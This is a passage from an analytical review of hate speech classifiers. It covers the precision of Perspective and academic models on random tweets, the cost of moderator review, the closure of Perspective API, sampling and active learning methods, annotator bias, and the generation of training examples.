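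Average precision rose with the match between the types of hate in the datasets and in the sample (r = 0.76, p = 0.003), but had no significant relationship with the number of labelled posts (r = −0.47, p = 0.127). India had the highest average precision of the twelve. Religious hate made up 41% of the hate in its sample, and Indian datasets often cover religion. English has more labelled posts than any other language in the study, but its datasets rarely cover political hate, which was common in the English tweets.

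With only twelve cases, these correlations are imprecise. The 95% intervals run from about 0.33 to 0.93 for the match and from −0.82 to 0.14 for the amount of data. The cases aren't fully independent either, since the English and United States samples share academic datasets.

Prevalence may also explain part of the first correlation. Average precision tends to be higher where hate is more common, and India had both the most hate and the highest score. In the 2026 figures, the correlation between prevalence and average precision is about 0.51 across the twelve samples, or 0.77 without Turkish, which Perspective doesn't support. Prevalence alone can therefore produce a correlation as strong as the one for matching targets. A better test would use a measure that doesn't depend on prevalence, such as the share of hate in the top 1% of scores.

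Perspective was the best model in ten of the twelve samples, and Jigsaw has not published its full training data, so the academic datasets are only a stand-in for it. If the correlations use each sample's best model, as seems likely, the second correlation is weak evidence about what happens when a developer adds labelled posts. The results do show that a lot of public data for a language does not guarantee a good classifier.

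The estimates for single samples are also uncertain. The Kenyan sample had 31 hateful tweets, and Perspective's average precision on it was 9.1% ± 6.1 percentage points. All the tweets come from one platform on one day, so a news event that day could have changed the mix of groups targeted.

### Nigerian tweets

NaijaHate allows a more direct comparison of training data because its models were trained for the study. The study collected 2.2 billion tweets from users who gave a location in Nigeria, and four Nigerian annotators from different ethnic groups labelled 35,976 of them. A random sample of about 30,000 was used only for testing, and 49 of those tweets (0.16%) were hateful.

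The team built the training data in two steps. They first searched for 89 words associated with hate and 45 names of groups that are often attacked, and labelled 1,607 tweets. They then trained a model on those tweets, ran it on 100 million others, labelled 100 from the top tenth of its scores, and added them to the training data. Repeating this 25 times gave another 2,405 tweets with a majority label.

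The search words were a poor guide to real hate. About 94% of the hateful tweets in the random sample contained none of them, compared with only 7.5% of those in the first training set and 72.5% of those in the second.

The team then cut the two training sets to the same size, with the same share of each label. Models trained on the second, more varied set had consistently higher average precision on the random sample. This is some of the strongest evidence that variety helps, since neither size nor the share of hate can explain the gain. However, the harmless tweets also differed, because those in the second set had received high scores from a hate classifier. They were probably harder to tell apart from hate, and some of the gain may come from them.

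The choice of dataset made an even larger difference. The table shows the average precision of XLM-T, a multilingual BERT-type model pretrained on tweets, after training on each of four datasets.

| Training data | Average precision on random Nigerian tweets |
|---|---|
| HateXplain (mostly United States English) | 0.6% |
| Nigerian tweets about elections and protests | 1.9% |
| Nigerian tweets about Fulani herdsmen | 3.3% |
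| NaijaHate | 22.5% |

The classifier trained on HateXplain did far worse than the one trained on NaijaHate, even though HateXplain has about 20,000 posts and the NaijaHate training set has about 4,000. One cause was vocabulary. The HateXplain model gave very high hate scores to tweets containing a Hausa phrase that means "how are you", because a word in the phrase is spelled like an antisemitic slur. The two other Nigerian datasets show that local posts aren't enough if they cover only one target or a few events. But the comparison favours NaijaHate, because the same annotators labelled its training and test tweets by the same rules.

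The best models in the study reached an average precision of 34% on the random sample, compared with up to 84% on held-out training data and up to 90% on a set of tweets that various classifiers had ranked highly, half of which were hateful. The researchers say that biased test sets overestimate real performance at least twofold. That is true of the precision a moderator would see, but the rarity of hateful posts alone could account for the whole gap, as with English in HateDay.

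The size of this advantage is uncertain. In HateDay, a classifier trained on NaijaHate scored 30.9% on Nigerian tweets, compared with 8.6% for Perspective. In the 2026 follow-up, Perspective was the best model for Nigeria with only 5%, so the Nigerian classifier must have scored no more than that. The new definition may have caused the drop, but the new random sample contained only 51 hateful tweets, so a few of them can change the result a lot.

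### The cost of human review

When precision is this low, a platform can't safely delete whatever the classifier flags. It can have people check the flagged posts instead. The share of all posts they must check is

share reviewed = recall × prevalence / precision

In HateDay, reviewers would have to check at least 10% of all tweets to catch more than 80% of the hateful ones. At a prevalence of 0.7%, about one in every 18 tweets they checked would be hateful. For English alone, 10% is 5.1 million tweets a day. Checking each of those once would take about 6,400 people, each reviewing 100 tweets an hour for eight hours. In Turkish, checking 10% of tweets caught only about 40% of the hateful ones.

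NaijaHate's best classifier did better. Checking the 1% of Nigerian tweets it scored as most likely to be hateful, about 9,200 a day, caught 60% of the hate. That figure could easily be off by 14 points because it is based on only 49 hateful tweets. Checking 10% of tweets raised the share caught only to 76%. The remaining quarter was evidently scattered among tweets the classifier had given low scores, so finding it by hiring more reviewers would be very expensive.

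Tonneau and colleagues (2026) suggest first checking the tweets that many people will see. Two-thirds of hateful tweets got no likes, replies or shares in their first ten minutes, while the 11% with the most engagement got 80% of the total. In a simulation with three reviewers per tweet, catching 80% of hateful tweets in all eight languages would cost 16.6% of Twitter's 2021 revenue, while preventing 80% of the early engagement with them would cost 7.9%.

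The second figure is probably too optimistic. The simulation ranks tweets partly by their engagement in the first ten minutes, then counts that engagement as prevented, although it happened before the ranking could be made. It also assumes that reviewers recognise every hateful tweet they check. Still, the general idea seems sound, since a ranking can be useful even when no threshold gives acceptable precision. Half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. The team also tested GPT-5.1, which caught much of the hate but with very low precision.

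### What platforms publish

Platforms have private models and information that researchers lack, such as user reports and an author's history, so their systems may work better than public classifiers, but their published figures don't show whether they do. For hateful conduct, Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* covers prevalence, the amount of content acted on, the share of that content Meta found before anyone reported it (the "proactive rate"), appeals and restored posts, but not precision or recall.

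The proactive rate is easily mistaken for recall. A platform might have 2,000 hateful posts, of which its software finds 95 and users report another 5. If the platform removes all 100, its proactive rate is 95%, even though it has removed only 5% of the hateful posts. Leaked documents cited in the 2026 study indicate that Facebook also removed only about 5% of hateful content in 2021.

Meta has begun to publish a precision figure for all its rules together, but not for hate speech alone. Its overview for the first half of 2026 puts "enforcement precision" at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. A platform can reach such a figure by acting only on the clearest cases and missing the rest. In an earlier report, *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta stated that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. Because most content is harmless and stays up, that could be true even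 if many removals were mistakes. If a platform removed 0.2% of its content and half of those removals were wrong, it would have wrongly removed 0.1% of all content.

Tonneau and colleagues rechecked their sample of tweets after five months and found that 20.4% of the hateful ones were gone. That figure includes tweets that users deleted themselves; account suspensions accounted for 8.6%. Hateful tweets were removed at most about three percentage points more often than comparable harmless ones.

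Poor detection of borderline cases is unlikely to be the main reason, because tweets that all three annotators had marked as hateful disappeared no more often than tweets that only one had marked. Staffing and priorities, which better training data would not have fixed, probably mattered more, although the company also changed owners during those five months.

### The end of Perspective

Perspective, the strongest model in most of these tests, is still running in early December 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31 as its last day and offers no help with moving to another service. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access in February.

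Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, found 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Its closure means nobody will be able to repeat the HateDay tests on it or run it on new posts. Repeating them was already difficult because Jigsaw retrained the model without publishing version numbers. When other researchers rescored one collection of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, which will still allow comparisons on those texts.

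They also point out that Jigsaw adjusted the scores to a dataset in which half the comments were toxic. Even if a score of 0.9 meant a 90% chance of toxicity in that dataset, it would mean only about a 6% chance on a platform where 0.7% of posts are toxic. A developer who switches to another classifier will have to choose a new threshold anyway, which requires a random sample of the platform's own posts.

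Perspective outperforms academic classifiers, but outsiders can't tell whether its advantage came from the amount of training data, its variety or the labelling. Jigsaw trained it on 38 million records in 18 languages, far more than any academic team had, but never fully documented where those records came from or who labelled them. Tonneau and colleagues credit Perspective's success to Jigsaw's focus on real-world use and unfamiliar posts.

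## Collecting and labelling a wider range of real posts

Developers have tried several compromises between random sampling, which finds very little hate, and searching for chosen words, which finds mostly hate that contains those words. All of these compromises make hateful posts more likely to be selected, but most rely on a word list or an earlier classifier, which can leave the same gaps in the dataset.

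### Adding likely abuse to a random sample

Founta and colleagues started with 32 million tweets from Twitter's public stream, which supplied 1% of all tweets. They removed spam, retweets and non-English tweets, then drew 70,000 of the rest at random. They added 10,000 tweets that a sentiment program had scored as strongly negative and that contained at least one word from two lists of offensive terms.

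Almost half of the labels in the added part were abusive or hateful, compared with about 4% in a random part of the same size. Annotators therefore needed about two labels, rather than 25, to find one abusive or hateful tweet. These shares don't fit the figure for the whole dataset, where 18.5% of all judgements were abusive or hateful. Seven parts at 4% and one at 50% would average only about 10%.

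Every added tweet contains an offensive word, so this step adds no implicit hate. The random tweets can include some, but only at the rate it naturally occurs. At the reported rates of abuse, the 70,000 random tweets would supply about 2,800 abusive ones and the 10,000 added tweets about 5,000, so most of the abusive tweets would contain a listed word because they were selected for it.

Developers who record each post's chance of selection can correct for the extra abuse in a filtered sample when they estimate prevalence. *A large-scale crowdsourced analysis of abuse against women journalists and politicians* (2019) describes this approach, which weights each labelled post by 1/s, where s is its chance of selection. Suppose a filter flags 10,000 of a million posts, and annotators label 1,000 flagged posts and 1,000 of the others. If they find 200 hateful posts among the flagged ones and two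 among the others, the estimated total is 200 × 10 + 2 × 990 = 3,980, a prevalence of 0.4%. The two unflagged posts account for about half of that estimate, and finding a third would raise it by about a quarter. Weighting removes the bias on average, but it doesn't add variety to the few unflagged examples.

### Pooling nominations from several classifiers

Pooling comes from research on search engines, where people judge the documents that a range of different systems rank highly. Rahman, Murthy and colleagues (2021), in *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, adapted it as follows:

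1. They collected a large random sample of tweets without using search words.
2. They trained five types of model, from logistic regression to BERT, on each of five older datasets.
3. They put a tweet in the pool if any of the resulting classifiers scored it above a threshold.
4. They drew tweets at random from the pool, and three crowd workers labelled each one.

They drew at random because labelling only the highest-scoring tweets had turned up less varied hate.

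The project produced 9,667 labelled tweets for about $5,000. Nearly half came from pilot rounds, and the team analysed only the 4,999 labelled with the final instructions. The tweets came from 9,534 authors, of whom only seven had more than two tweets, and the most prolific had 15. Recognising authors would therefore barely help a classifier on this dataset, unlike on Waseem and Hovy's. About 14% of the tweets in the final set were hateful, a much higher share than in a random sample.

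Rahman and colleagues measured variety by dividing the number of hateful tweets without a known hate word by the number with one. The result was 14.6% for the pooled data and 10.4% for Founta and colleagues' dataset. As shares of all hateful tweets, these are about 12.7% and 9.4%, so pooling raised the share by only about three percentage points. They reported zero for four datasets collected with search words, including Waseem and Hovy's. That zero looks like an assumption, since many abusive tweets in Waseem and Hovy's dataset contain no openly abusive word.

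The nominating classifiers probably passed some of their blind spots on to the pooled data. In the test part of that data, 89% of hateful tweets contained a known hate word, but so did 64% of the harmless ones, which suggests that the classifiers often nominated tweets for their vocabulary. At least four of the five older datasets came from keyword searches. A tweet cannot be selected if every classifier scores it below the threshold, so using many classifiers helps only if they miss different tweets.

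A BERT model trained on the pooled data found 55% of the hateful test tweets that contained a hate word but only 27% of those that didn't. The second figure is very uncertain because there were only 15 such tweets, of which the model found four.

Relying on a single classifier to select posts can skew the data more. *Overview of the HASOC track at FIRE 2020* (Mandl, Modha and colleagues, 2020) describes a contest whose organisers deliberately used a weak classifier trained on two older collections of offensive posts. They kept every tweet it flagged and 5% of the rest. Of the 1,856 English training tweets that annotators labelled hateful, offensive or profane, 1,377 were merely profane and 158 were hateful. The organisers blamed the sampling method for the large amount of profanity. Including some unflagged posts is still sensible, because it gives every post a chance of selection.

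### Active learning

In active learning, a model trained on the labels collected so far picks the posts that annotators label next. The usual rule, called least confidence, picks posts whose predicted probability of abuse is closest to 0.5, because labelling them should improve the model most.

Kirk, Vidgen and Hale (2022), in *Is More Data Better?*, simulated this with Wikipedia comments and Founta and colleagues' tweets, which were already labelled, by hiding each label until the model selected that post. They built pools of 20,000 posts in which 50%, 10% or 5% were abusive. A small BERT-type model started with 20 posts chosen by keyword, then selected 50 at a time, up to 2,000.

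| Pool | Share of abuse | Labels needed for 90% of the full-training score | Best macro-F1 with up to 2,000 labels | Macro-F1 with all 20,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 50% | 170 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| Wikipedia comments | 10% | 170 | 86.6 | 85.9 |
| Wikipedia comments | 5% | 220 | 85.5 | 80.7 |
| Tweets | 50% | 170 | 93.8 | 93.9 |
| Tweets | 10% | 220 | 90.2 | 90.4 |
| Tweets | 5% | 300 | 85.6 | 84.4 |

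With at most 2,000 labels, the model matched or beat full training in four of the six pools and came within 0.2 points in the other two. In the pool of Wikipedia comments where 5% were abusive, it overtook full training after about 300 labels.

Much of this efficiency comes from pretraining, since random selection also needed few labels. To reach the 90% mark, random selection needed 150 more labels than active learning on the Wikipedia pool with 10% abuse, and 100 more on the pool with 5%. The advantage over full training may also come partly from class balance, because least confidence picked far more abusive posts than a random sample would contain. The table also slightly favours active learning, because it reports the best score from any stage.

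The test posts came from the same sources as the training posts, so these scores provide little evidence about variety. The models did transfer between the two sources, but Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that both contain mostly explicit abuse. Even the lowest share of abuse they used, 5%, is several times the prevalence of hate on Twitter.

*Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (Silcock and Löwe, 2026) tested whether active learning can repair a narrow starting set. The target was hate against religious groups, which made up 1.34% of a collection of social media comments. The starting set had 50 hateful comments, all about Muslims, and 50 other comments. The model then chose 100 comments at a time to find hate against Jews, Christians and other religious groups.

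With least-confidence sampling, the final classifier recognised only 2% of the hateful test comments about the other groups, which was worse than with random sampling. This is probably because a model trained only on hate against Muslims confidently scores other religious hate as harmless, so the method never selects it for labelling. With discriminative active learning, the classifier recognised 55%. This method trains a second model to tell labelled posts from unlabelled ones, then selects the posts that look least like the labelled ones.

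The classifier's overall F1 with discriminative active learning did not differ significantly from the best strategy's, so overall F1 alone would not have shown which strategies missed most of the other groups. Silcock and Löwe averaged over 25 runs, but the test set had only 63 hateful comments about the omitted groups, and precision stayed below 0.2 for every strategy. A starting set about a single group is also an extreme case. In a similar test with news topics, almost every strategy found the omitted topic. Still, the experiment is strong evidence that how a developer chooses posts can matter greatly when the labelling budget is fixed.

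Active learning may add little once a filter has raised the share of hateful posts. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) used a language model to filter 277,902 German TikTok comments down to 25,974 about immigration, roughly 22% of which were hostile to immigrants. None of the four active learning strategies they tested reliably beat random sampling from that pool, probably because a random sample already contained plenty of hostile comments.

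The filter may itself miss some comments about immigration. Hakimi and colleagues had another language model check 500 of the discarded comments, and it found none about immigration. The true rate could still be as high as 0.6%, or about 1,500 of the discarded comments. The check would also miss any that both language models fail to recognise.

### Repeated rounds, quotas and author caps

A team without a large existing dataset can train a classifier on a first batch of labelled posts and use it to select more posts to label. In *Automated hate speech detection in a low-resource environment*, Roberts describes two rounds of collecting tweets about South African controversies. In the first, annotators labelled 4,799 tweets, mostly about protests at a school and murders on farms, and marked 9.8% as hateful. A classifier trained on these then scored tweets about seven further topics. The team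 took half of the second round from higher-scoring tweets and half from lower-scoring ones.

In the higher-scoring half, 15.7% of tweets were hateful, compared with 5.9% in the lower-scoring half. Taking 90% of the second round from the higher-scoring tweets would have raised its share of hateful tweets from 10.8% to almost 15%. But Roberts warns that topics covered well in the first round are more likely to be selected later, so early gaps can persist. Annotators have to label more tweets from the lower-scoring half to find each hateful one, but they may find hate that the first round missed. On Nigerian tweets, Tonneau and colleagues got better results from repeated rounds than from search words alone, but most of the hateful tweets they found still contained a search word.

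Quotas set in advance how many posts should come from each target group, country or platform. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023) used quotas to build CREHate, a dataset of 1,580 posts described in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*. They drew 980 posts from an older, mostly American dataset and balanced them by target group. They then added 150 posts each from Australia, Britain, Singapore and South Africa, using search words supplied by people who had spent most of their lives there.

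This brought in local slurs and groups that an American list would miss. But the team still collected posts by keyword and fixed the share of hateful posts from each country at roughly 40% to 48%, so the dataset can't be used to estimate the prevalence of hate speech.

A quota helps only the groups it includes. When Tonneau and colleagues chose group names to search for in Nigerian tweets, they left out the Tiv, Kanuri, Ibibio and Ijaw peoples, whose names each appeared in fewer than one tweet in 10,000. Filling a quota for a group mentioned so rarely requires much more searching, usually with the same search words that make data narrow.

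Balancing a dataset on one property doesn't balance it on others. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, set quotas of 40% of comments from Reddit, 40% from Twitter and 20% from YouTube. Silcock and Löwe used this collection for their experiment, and it covered hate against religious groups very unevenly. Their test set had 47 hateful comments about Muslims and one about Mormons.

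Capping the number of posts per author is the easiest of these measures, since it only requires author names during collection. A cap matters most when collectors follow particular accounts, as Roberts did with prolific hateful users. Rahman and colleagues barely needed one because their tweets came from a large random sample. A cap doesn't filter out the same slogan posted by many authors, so developers also need to remove near-duplicates.

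### How annotators' backgrounds affect the labels

Varied posts are of limited use if annotators misread some of them. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied African American English, a dialect common among African Americans but not limited to them. They estimated each tweet's dialect from its words and trained classifiers on two widely used datasets.

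The classifier trained on Davidson and colleagues' data wrongly flagged 46% of harmless tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in white-aligned English. The one trained on Founta and colleagues' data wrongly flagged 26% and 4.5%, respectively, as abusive. The problem mainly concerns offensive language, since the first classifier wrongly labelled only 0.8% of the African American English tweets as hate speech, compared with 3.8% of those in white-aligned English.

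Labelling explains at least part of this. Sap and colleagues asked separate groups of workers about 1,351 tweets. Workers who saw only the text said 42.5% of the tweets in African American English could offend someone. The figure fell to 33% when the task stated the dialect, and to 30% when it asked workers to consider the author's likely race. Some workers may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced, so the lower figures aren't necessarily correct.

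The way the tweets were collected may also contribute, because Davidson and colleagues' lexicon search probably found few ordinary, harmless tweets in the dialect. But *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found the same kind of bias in classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets, so one team's search list can't fully explain the bias.

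The HASOC contest data shows how this can happen. Students in Gujarat, India, labelled the English tweets. One tweet published as an example of hate urges fathers to do better by their children and addresses them with a variant of the n-word. It reads more like a scolding from within a community than an attack on it. Annotators agreed on 83% of the English tweets when deciding whether they were hateful, offensive or profane, but that doesn't rule out a shared misunderstanding.

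Annotators' beliefs also affect their labels. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) reports that Perspective's scores for anti-Black posts matched the ratings of annotators with more racist beliefs better than those of other annotators.

CREHate measures how hate speech labels differ between countries. Five people from each of Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States labelled every post, and the researchers took the majority label in each country. All five countries agreed on only 56.2% of posts. Between pairs of countries, agreement was highest for Australia and Britain, at 83.7%, and lowest for Singapore and South Africa, at 74.0%.

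Much of this disagreement would also occur within one country, because two small groups rarely agree on every post. Lee and colleagues therefore compared randomly mixed groups of five. Average agreement between countries was 2.58 standard deviations lower than between the mixed groups. With 1,580 posts, one standard deviation can be at most about one percentage point, so nationality lowered agreement by less than three points on average. The effect was larger for Singapore and South Africa, but the team recruited Singaporeans through a different service, which may explain some of the difference.

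### What to do about disagreement

One response is to recruit more varied annotators. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity* (Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) reports that raters who identify with the group under discussion give more nuanced ratings than random raters. But majority voting can discard what those raters add. About 75% of the workers in Sap and colleagues' experiment were white. If a team randomly assigned five workers from such a pool to each tweet, people who weren't white would form a majority on only about 10% of tweets. A team can instead assign posts to annotators who know the dialect or belong to the target group, but it must first identify which posts need them.

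Another option is to publish every annotator's label, so that developers can later choose whose judgements to follow. Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus*, argue for this because disagreement can contain information about ambiguous posts and about annotators' experiences. This approach requires several labels per post, so a fixed budget covers fewer posts. Platforms would also still have to decide which posts to remove.

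The dataset they describe is the one Kennedy and colleagues built, and it also adjusts for how strict each annotator is. It has 50,070 comments labelled by 11,143 people in the United States. Annotators answered ten questions about each comment, including whether it was insulting, dehumanising or violent. A statistical model then combined the answers into one score:

log(pₖ / pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − τₖ

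Here pₖ is the probability that an annotator gives a comment rating k on one question. θ is the comment's hatefulness, δ is the question's difficulty, τₖ is the difficulty of rating k compared with the rating below it, and α is the annotator's severity. Despite the name "severity", a higher α means the annotator needs more convincing before calling a comment hateful.

Suppose θ is 1 and δ and τₖ are 0. An annotator with an α of −1 then has odds of e², or about 7.4, to 1 of choosing the higher of the two ratings. For an annotator with an α of 1, the odds are even. The model can therefore give a comment the same score whichever of them labels it. To make annotators comparable, the team gave each person 20 ordinary comments and six from a shared set of 70.

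This measured individual differences well, with a reliability of 94% for the severity estimates, but the gain for classifiers was small. A RoBERTa model that predicted the hatefulness score directly had a correlation of 0.839 with it, and the best version, which predicted the separate answers and used annotator severity, reached 0.843. Quality checks removed about a quarter of the annotators and a fifth of the comments, leaving 39,565 comments. At $7 per person, the original labelling would have cost about $78,000.

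Each annotator's severity is a single number, so it can't represent someone who is strict about racism but lenient about sexism. It also can't correct a mistake that most annotators share. If nearly all of them read a friendly phrase in African American English as an insult, the model will treat the phrase as hateful, because it has no outside standard to compare their ratings with.

Annotators disagree less when shared guidelines give them the same rule to apply. In a pilot, Hakimi and colleagues asked annotators for a single judgement on whether a comment was anti-immigrant, and agreement was only 0.175 on Fleiss' kappa. They then asked separately whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration and whether it portrayed immigrants negatively. Agreement rose to between 0.43 and 0.49 on Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure. Most of the remaining disagreement was about whether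 the portrayal was negative.

Rahman and colleagues also split the task into steps, but Fleiss' kappa was only 0.16. Their annotators agreed 72% of the time, but the kappa implies that they would have agreed about 67% of the time by chance, because most labels were "not hateful". Splitting the task therefore doesn't guarantee consistent labels, at least when the posts cover many targets and topics.

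The best way to label posts depends on what the classifier is for. A platform enforcing one policy needs labels that follow it, so it makes sense to use strict guidelines and annotators who understand the dialects and references in the posts. A researcher studying how different communities perceive hate needs each annotator's labels.

### Harm, privacy and access to data

Methods that find more hate also expose annotators to more of it. Rahman and colleagues mention annotators who had nightmares after labelling news articles, but knew of no research on how repeated exposure to hate speech affects annotators. Active learning reduces exposure to abuse, but by less than it reduces the number of labels. Labelling all of Kirk and colleagues' pool with 5% abuse means reading 1,000 abusive posts. If half of the 300 posts chosen by active learning were abusive, annotators would read 150 abusive posts,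 a reduction of 85%, while labelling 98.5% fewer posts overall.

Platforms have large numbers of posts that moderators have judged but rarely share them, which Vidgen and Derczynski attribute to privacy, ethical and public relations concerns. Researchers who collect posts later can miss those that are no longer available. The study of abuse against women journalists and politicians, for example, sampled 2.2 million tweets from Twitter's full archive, excluding any deleted since publication. Collecting posts as they appear avoids this loss, but researchers may then be storing text that its author has since deleted.

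Founta's and Rahman's teams built their datasets with free access to Twitter's data, which the company ended in 2023. Mandl and colleagues used a public archive of tweets from May 2019. Other researchers can still search it for varied posts, but it doesn't cover recent events or slang. Much of the work from 2025 and 2026, including Silcock and Löwe's, reuses older datasets, although Gajewska used posts that a Polish social network's moderators had removed.

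Researchers can also collect comments through TikTok's Research API, a service for requesting public data. Hakimi and colleagues used it to collect 467,660 comments posted between January 2024 and September 2025. These are much newer than most public hate speech data, but they all come from the official accounts of six German political parties. A classifier trained on them would have recent examples of hostility to immigrants, but few examples of attacks on other groups or of how people talk about immigrants elsewhere on the platform.

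## Writing and generating examples to fill gaps

Some kinds of hate speech are so rare that developers would have to label an enormous number of collected posts to find enough examples. Developers can instead have people or language models write the missing examples.

### Writing posts that fool a classifier

Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from the Worst*, paid 20 annotators to write posts that a classifier would get wrong. The result was the Dynamically Generated Hate Speech Dataset, the collection that Khurana and colleagues later found transferred well to other datasets. The team worked in rounds:

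1. They trained a RoBERTa model on 468,928 posts from 11 existing datasets.
2. Annotators typed in hateful and harmless posts of their own and saw at once whether the model had misclassified them.
3. Other annotators checked the labels, and experts settled the disputed cases.
4. The team added the new posts to the training data, trained a new model and began another round.

Suppose an annotator types "I can't stand people who insult immigrants" and the model flags it as hateful. The sentence enters the training data labeled as harmless, so the next model trains on an example of hostile words and a group name occurring together without hate.

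Four rounds produced 41,255 posts, 54% of them hateful. The share of posts that fooled the model fell from 54.7% in the first round to 34.3%, 27.8% and finally 27.7%. Annotators were getting better at fooling models, which would hide some of the improvement. But from the second round on, half the posts were edits that annotators made without seeing the model's predictions, which probably lowered the share. Subtle abuse still fooled the model 44.5% of the time in the last round, compared with 18.3% for threats.

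On HateCheck's short test cases, accuracy rose from 60% for the first model to 95% for the last. This probably overstates the improvement, because before the second round the team gave annotators a list of known weaknesses to exploit, and HateCheck tests many of the same ones. Vidgen also worked on both projects. The team found 21 posts that matched HateCheck cases except in capitalization and punctuation.

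Results on collected posts are more modest. *PersonaHate* reports that a public model trained on all four rounds had an F1 of 72.4 on HateXplain and 66.7 on the Measuring Hate Speech collection. It gives no scores for the first-round model, so it is unclear how much the written posts contributed.

A model trained only on the second round's roughly 8,000 posts had a macro-F1 of 74.9 on test posts from the fourth round. The first model, trained on almost 60 times as much data, scored 60.9. The choice of examples evidently mattered more here than their number. However, the small set also had the advantage that the same project wrote and labelled both its posts and the test posts. The 11 older datasets used to train the first model followed various definitions of hate and toxicity.

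### Changing a post just enough to flip its label

A minimal edit changes as little of a post as possible while reversing its label. "I do not like female engineering teachers" is sexist, for example, but without the word "female" it is an ordinary complaint. Developers train the classifier on both versions.

If every training post has such a twin, each word the edits leave unchanged occurs equally often under both labels. The probability of sexism given "engineering" is then 1/2, the same as in the whole dataset, so the word's PMI is log₂(0.5 / 0.5) = 0. The classifier can therefore no longer use a hashtag or search word as a shortcut. But "female" now occurs only in the sexist version and has a PMI of 1. If many edits remove the name of a group, they can strengthen the shortcut that causes false alarms on harmless posts about that group.

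Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, tested for this effect. They trained some BERT models on original posts alone and others on a mix of originals and human edits. The edits for hate speech came from Vidgen and colleagues' project. They tested the models on HateCheck and on posts from other datasets that mention a group or contain a gendered word.

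| Test posts | Training data | Hateful or sexist posts flagged | Harmless posts flagged | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, other dataset | originals | 56% | 36% | 60 |
| Hate speech, other dataset | with edits | 76% | 43% | 65 |
| Sexism, other dataset | originals | 36% | 16% | 57 |
| Sexism, other dataset | with edits | 67% | 37% | 65 |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | originals | 65% | 24% | 67 |
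| Hate speech, HateCheck | with edits | 87% | 8% | 88 |
| Sexism, HateCheck | originals | 43% | 32% | 49 |
| Sexism, HateCheck | with edits | 59% | 49% | 53 |

Macro-F1 rose in all four comparisons, but false alarms rose in three. On the posts from other datasets, the gap between the two flagging rates grew from 20 points to 33 for hate speech and from 20 to 30 for sexism, so the models had become better at telling the posts apart as well as more likely to flag them. On the HateCheck cases about women, the gap didn't grow, so the higher macro-F1 there came only from flagging more cases.

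False alarms on HateCheck were most common after training on edits to identity words, as the PMI calculation would predict. For hate speech, combining identity-word edits with other types, such as adding a negation, reduced false alarms without lowering F1.

Writing edits by hand is slow, so Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023), in *People Make Better Edits*, compared human edits with those of three language models, keeping the amount of training data the same for every classifier. For hate speech, classifiers trained with human edits performed best on other datasets. ChatGPT's edits were a close second, while those from two smaller models, Polyjuice and Flan-T5, did poorly. For sexism, a mixture of human and machine edits worked best. Human edits lowered scores on held-out posts from the training dataset, so a developer who tested only on such posts, as is usual, might have rejected them.

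The models often failed to change the label. Flan-T5 turned "Men are more willing to take risks than women" into a claim that men are less willing, which is still a stereotype. Two of the researchers checked 100 hate speech edits from each model and found that 42% of ChatGPT's and about 84% of those from the other two models had not flipped the label. The training data was labelled as if every edit had worked. ChatGPT also changed more than twice as many words per hate speech post as people did, so many of its edits were hardly minimal. ChatGPT still came a close second despite the wrong labels, which suggests that machine edits could do better if they were checked.

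### Generating posts in bulk

Language models can also write whole posts. For each of five labelled datasets, Wullach, Adler and Minkov (2020), in *Towards Hate Speech Detection at Large via Deep Generative Modeling*, fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2, an early language model, on the hateful posts and another on the harmless ones. Each copy wrote 600,000 short texts, and a BERT classifier selected the 100,000 of these that best fitted the intended label. This produced a million texts in total, far more than any of the five datasets contained.

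The team trained a neural network on one dataset, with and without the 200,000 texts generated from it, and tested it on another dataset. Averaged over ten pairs of datasets, recall rose from 15% to 43%, precision from 54% to 56%, and F1 from 17 to 47. Part of the gain in recall probably came from balance, because half of the added texts were meant to be hateful and most of the original datasets contained much less hate. The network flagged a post only when its confidence score was at least 70%, so a lower threshold might have caught some of the missed hate without new data. The labels were also noisy, since the researchers judged only 65% of the supposedly hateful texts in a sample of 1,000 texts to be hateful.

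Wullach, Adler and Minkov used stronger classifiers in a follow-up, *Fight Fire with Fire* (2021). They trained three BERT-type models on four of five datasets, with or without 240,000 generated texts, and tested them on the fifth. They report average relative gains in F1 of 7% to 32%. But when the models were tested on Davidson and colleagues' tweets, the scores listed for training without generated texts are identical to those of models trained on that same dataset, which looks like a copying error. F1 rose in all twelve remaining comparisons, by an average of about 6 points for BERT, 5 for RoBERTa and 13 for ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT. The researchers think the texts helped mainly by adding vocabulary, and warn that the models were still limited in detecting sarcasm and implicit hate.

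These experiments lacked a simple control: repeating the real posts instead of adding generated ones. Casula and Tonelli (2023) included this control in *Generation-Based Data Augmentation for Offensive Language Detection*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on 500 or 2,000 real posts and generated 2,000 more. With 500 tweets about American politics, Black Lives Matter and Covid, the average score on four test sets was 70.3 without additions. It rose to 75.9 with posts generated using Wullach and colleagues' method, and also to 75.9 with repeated posts.

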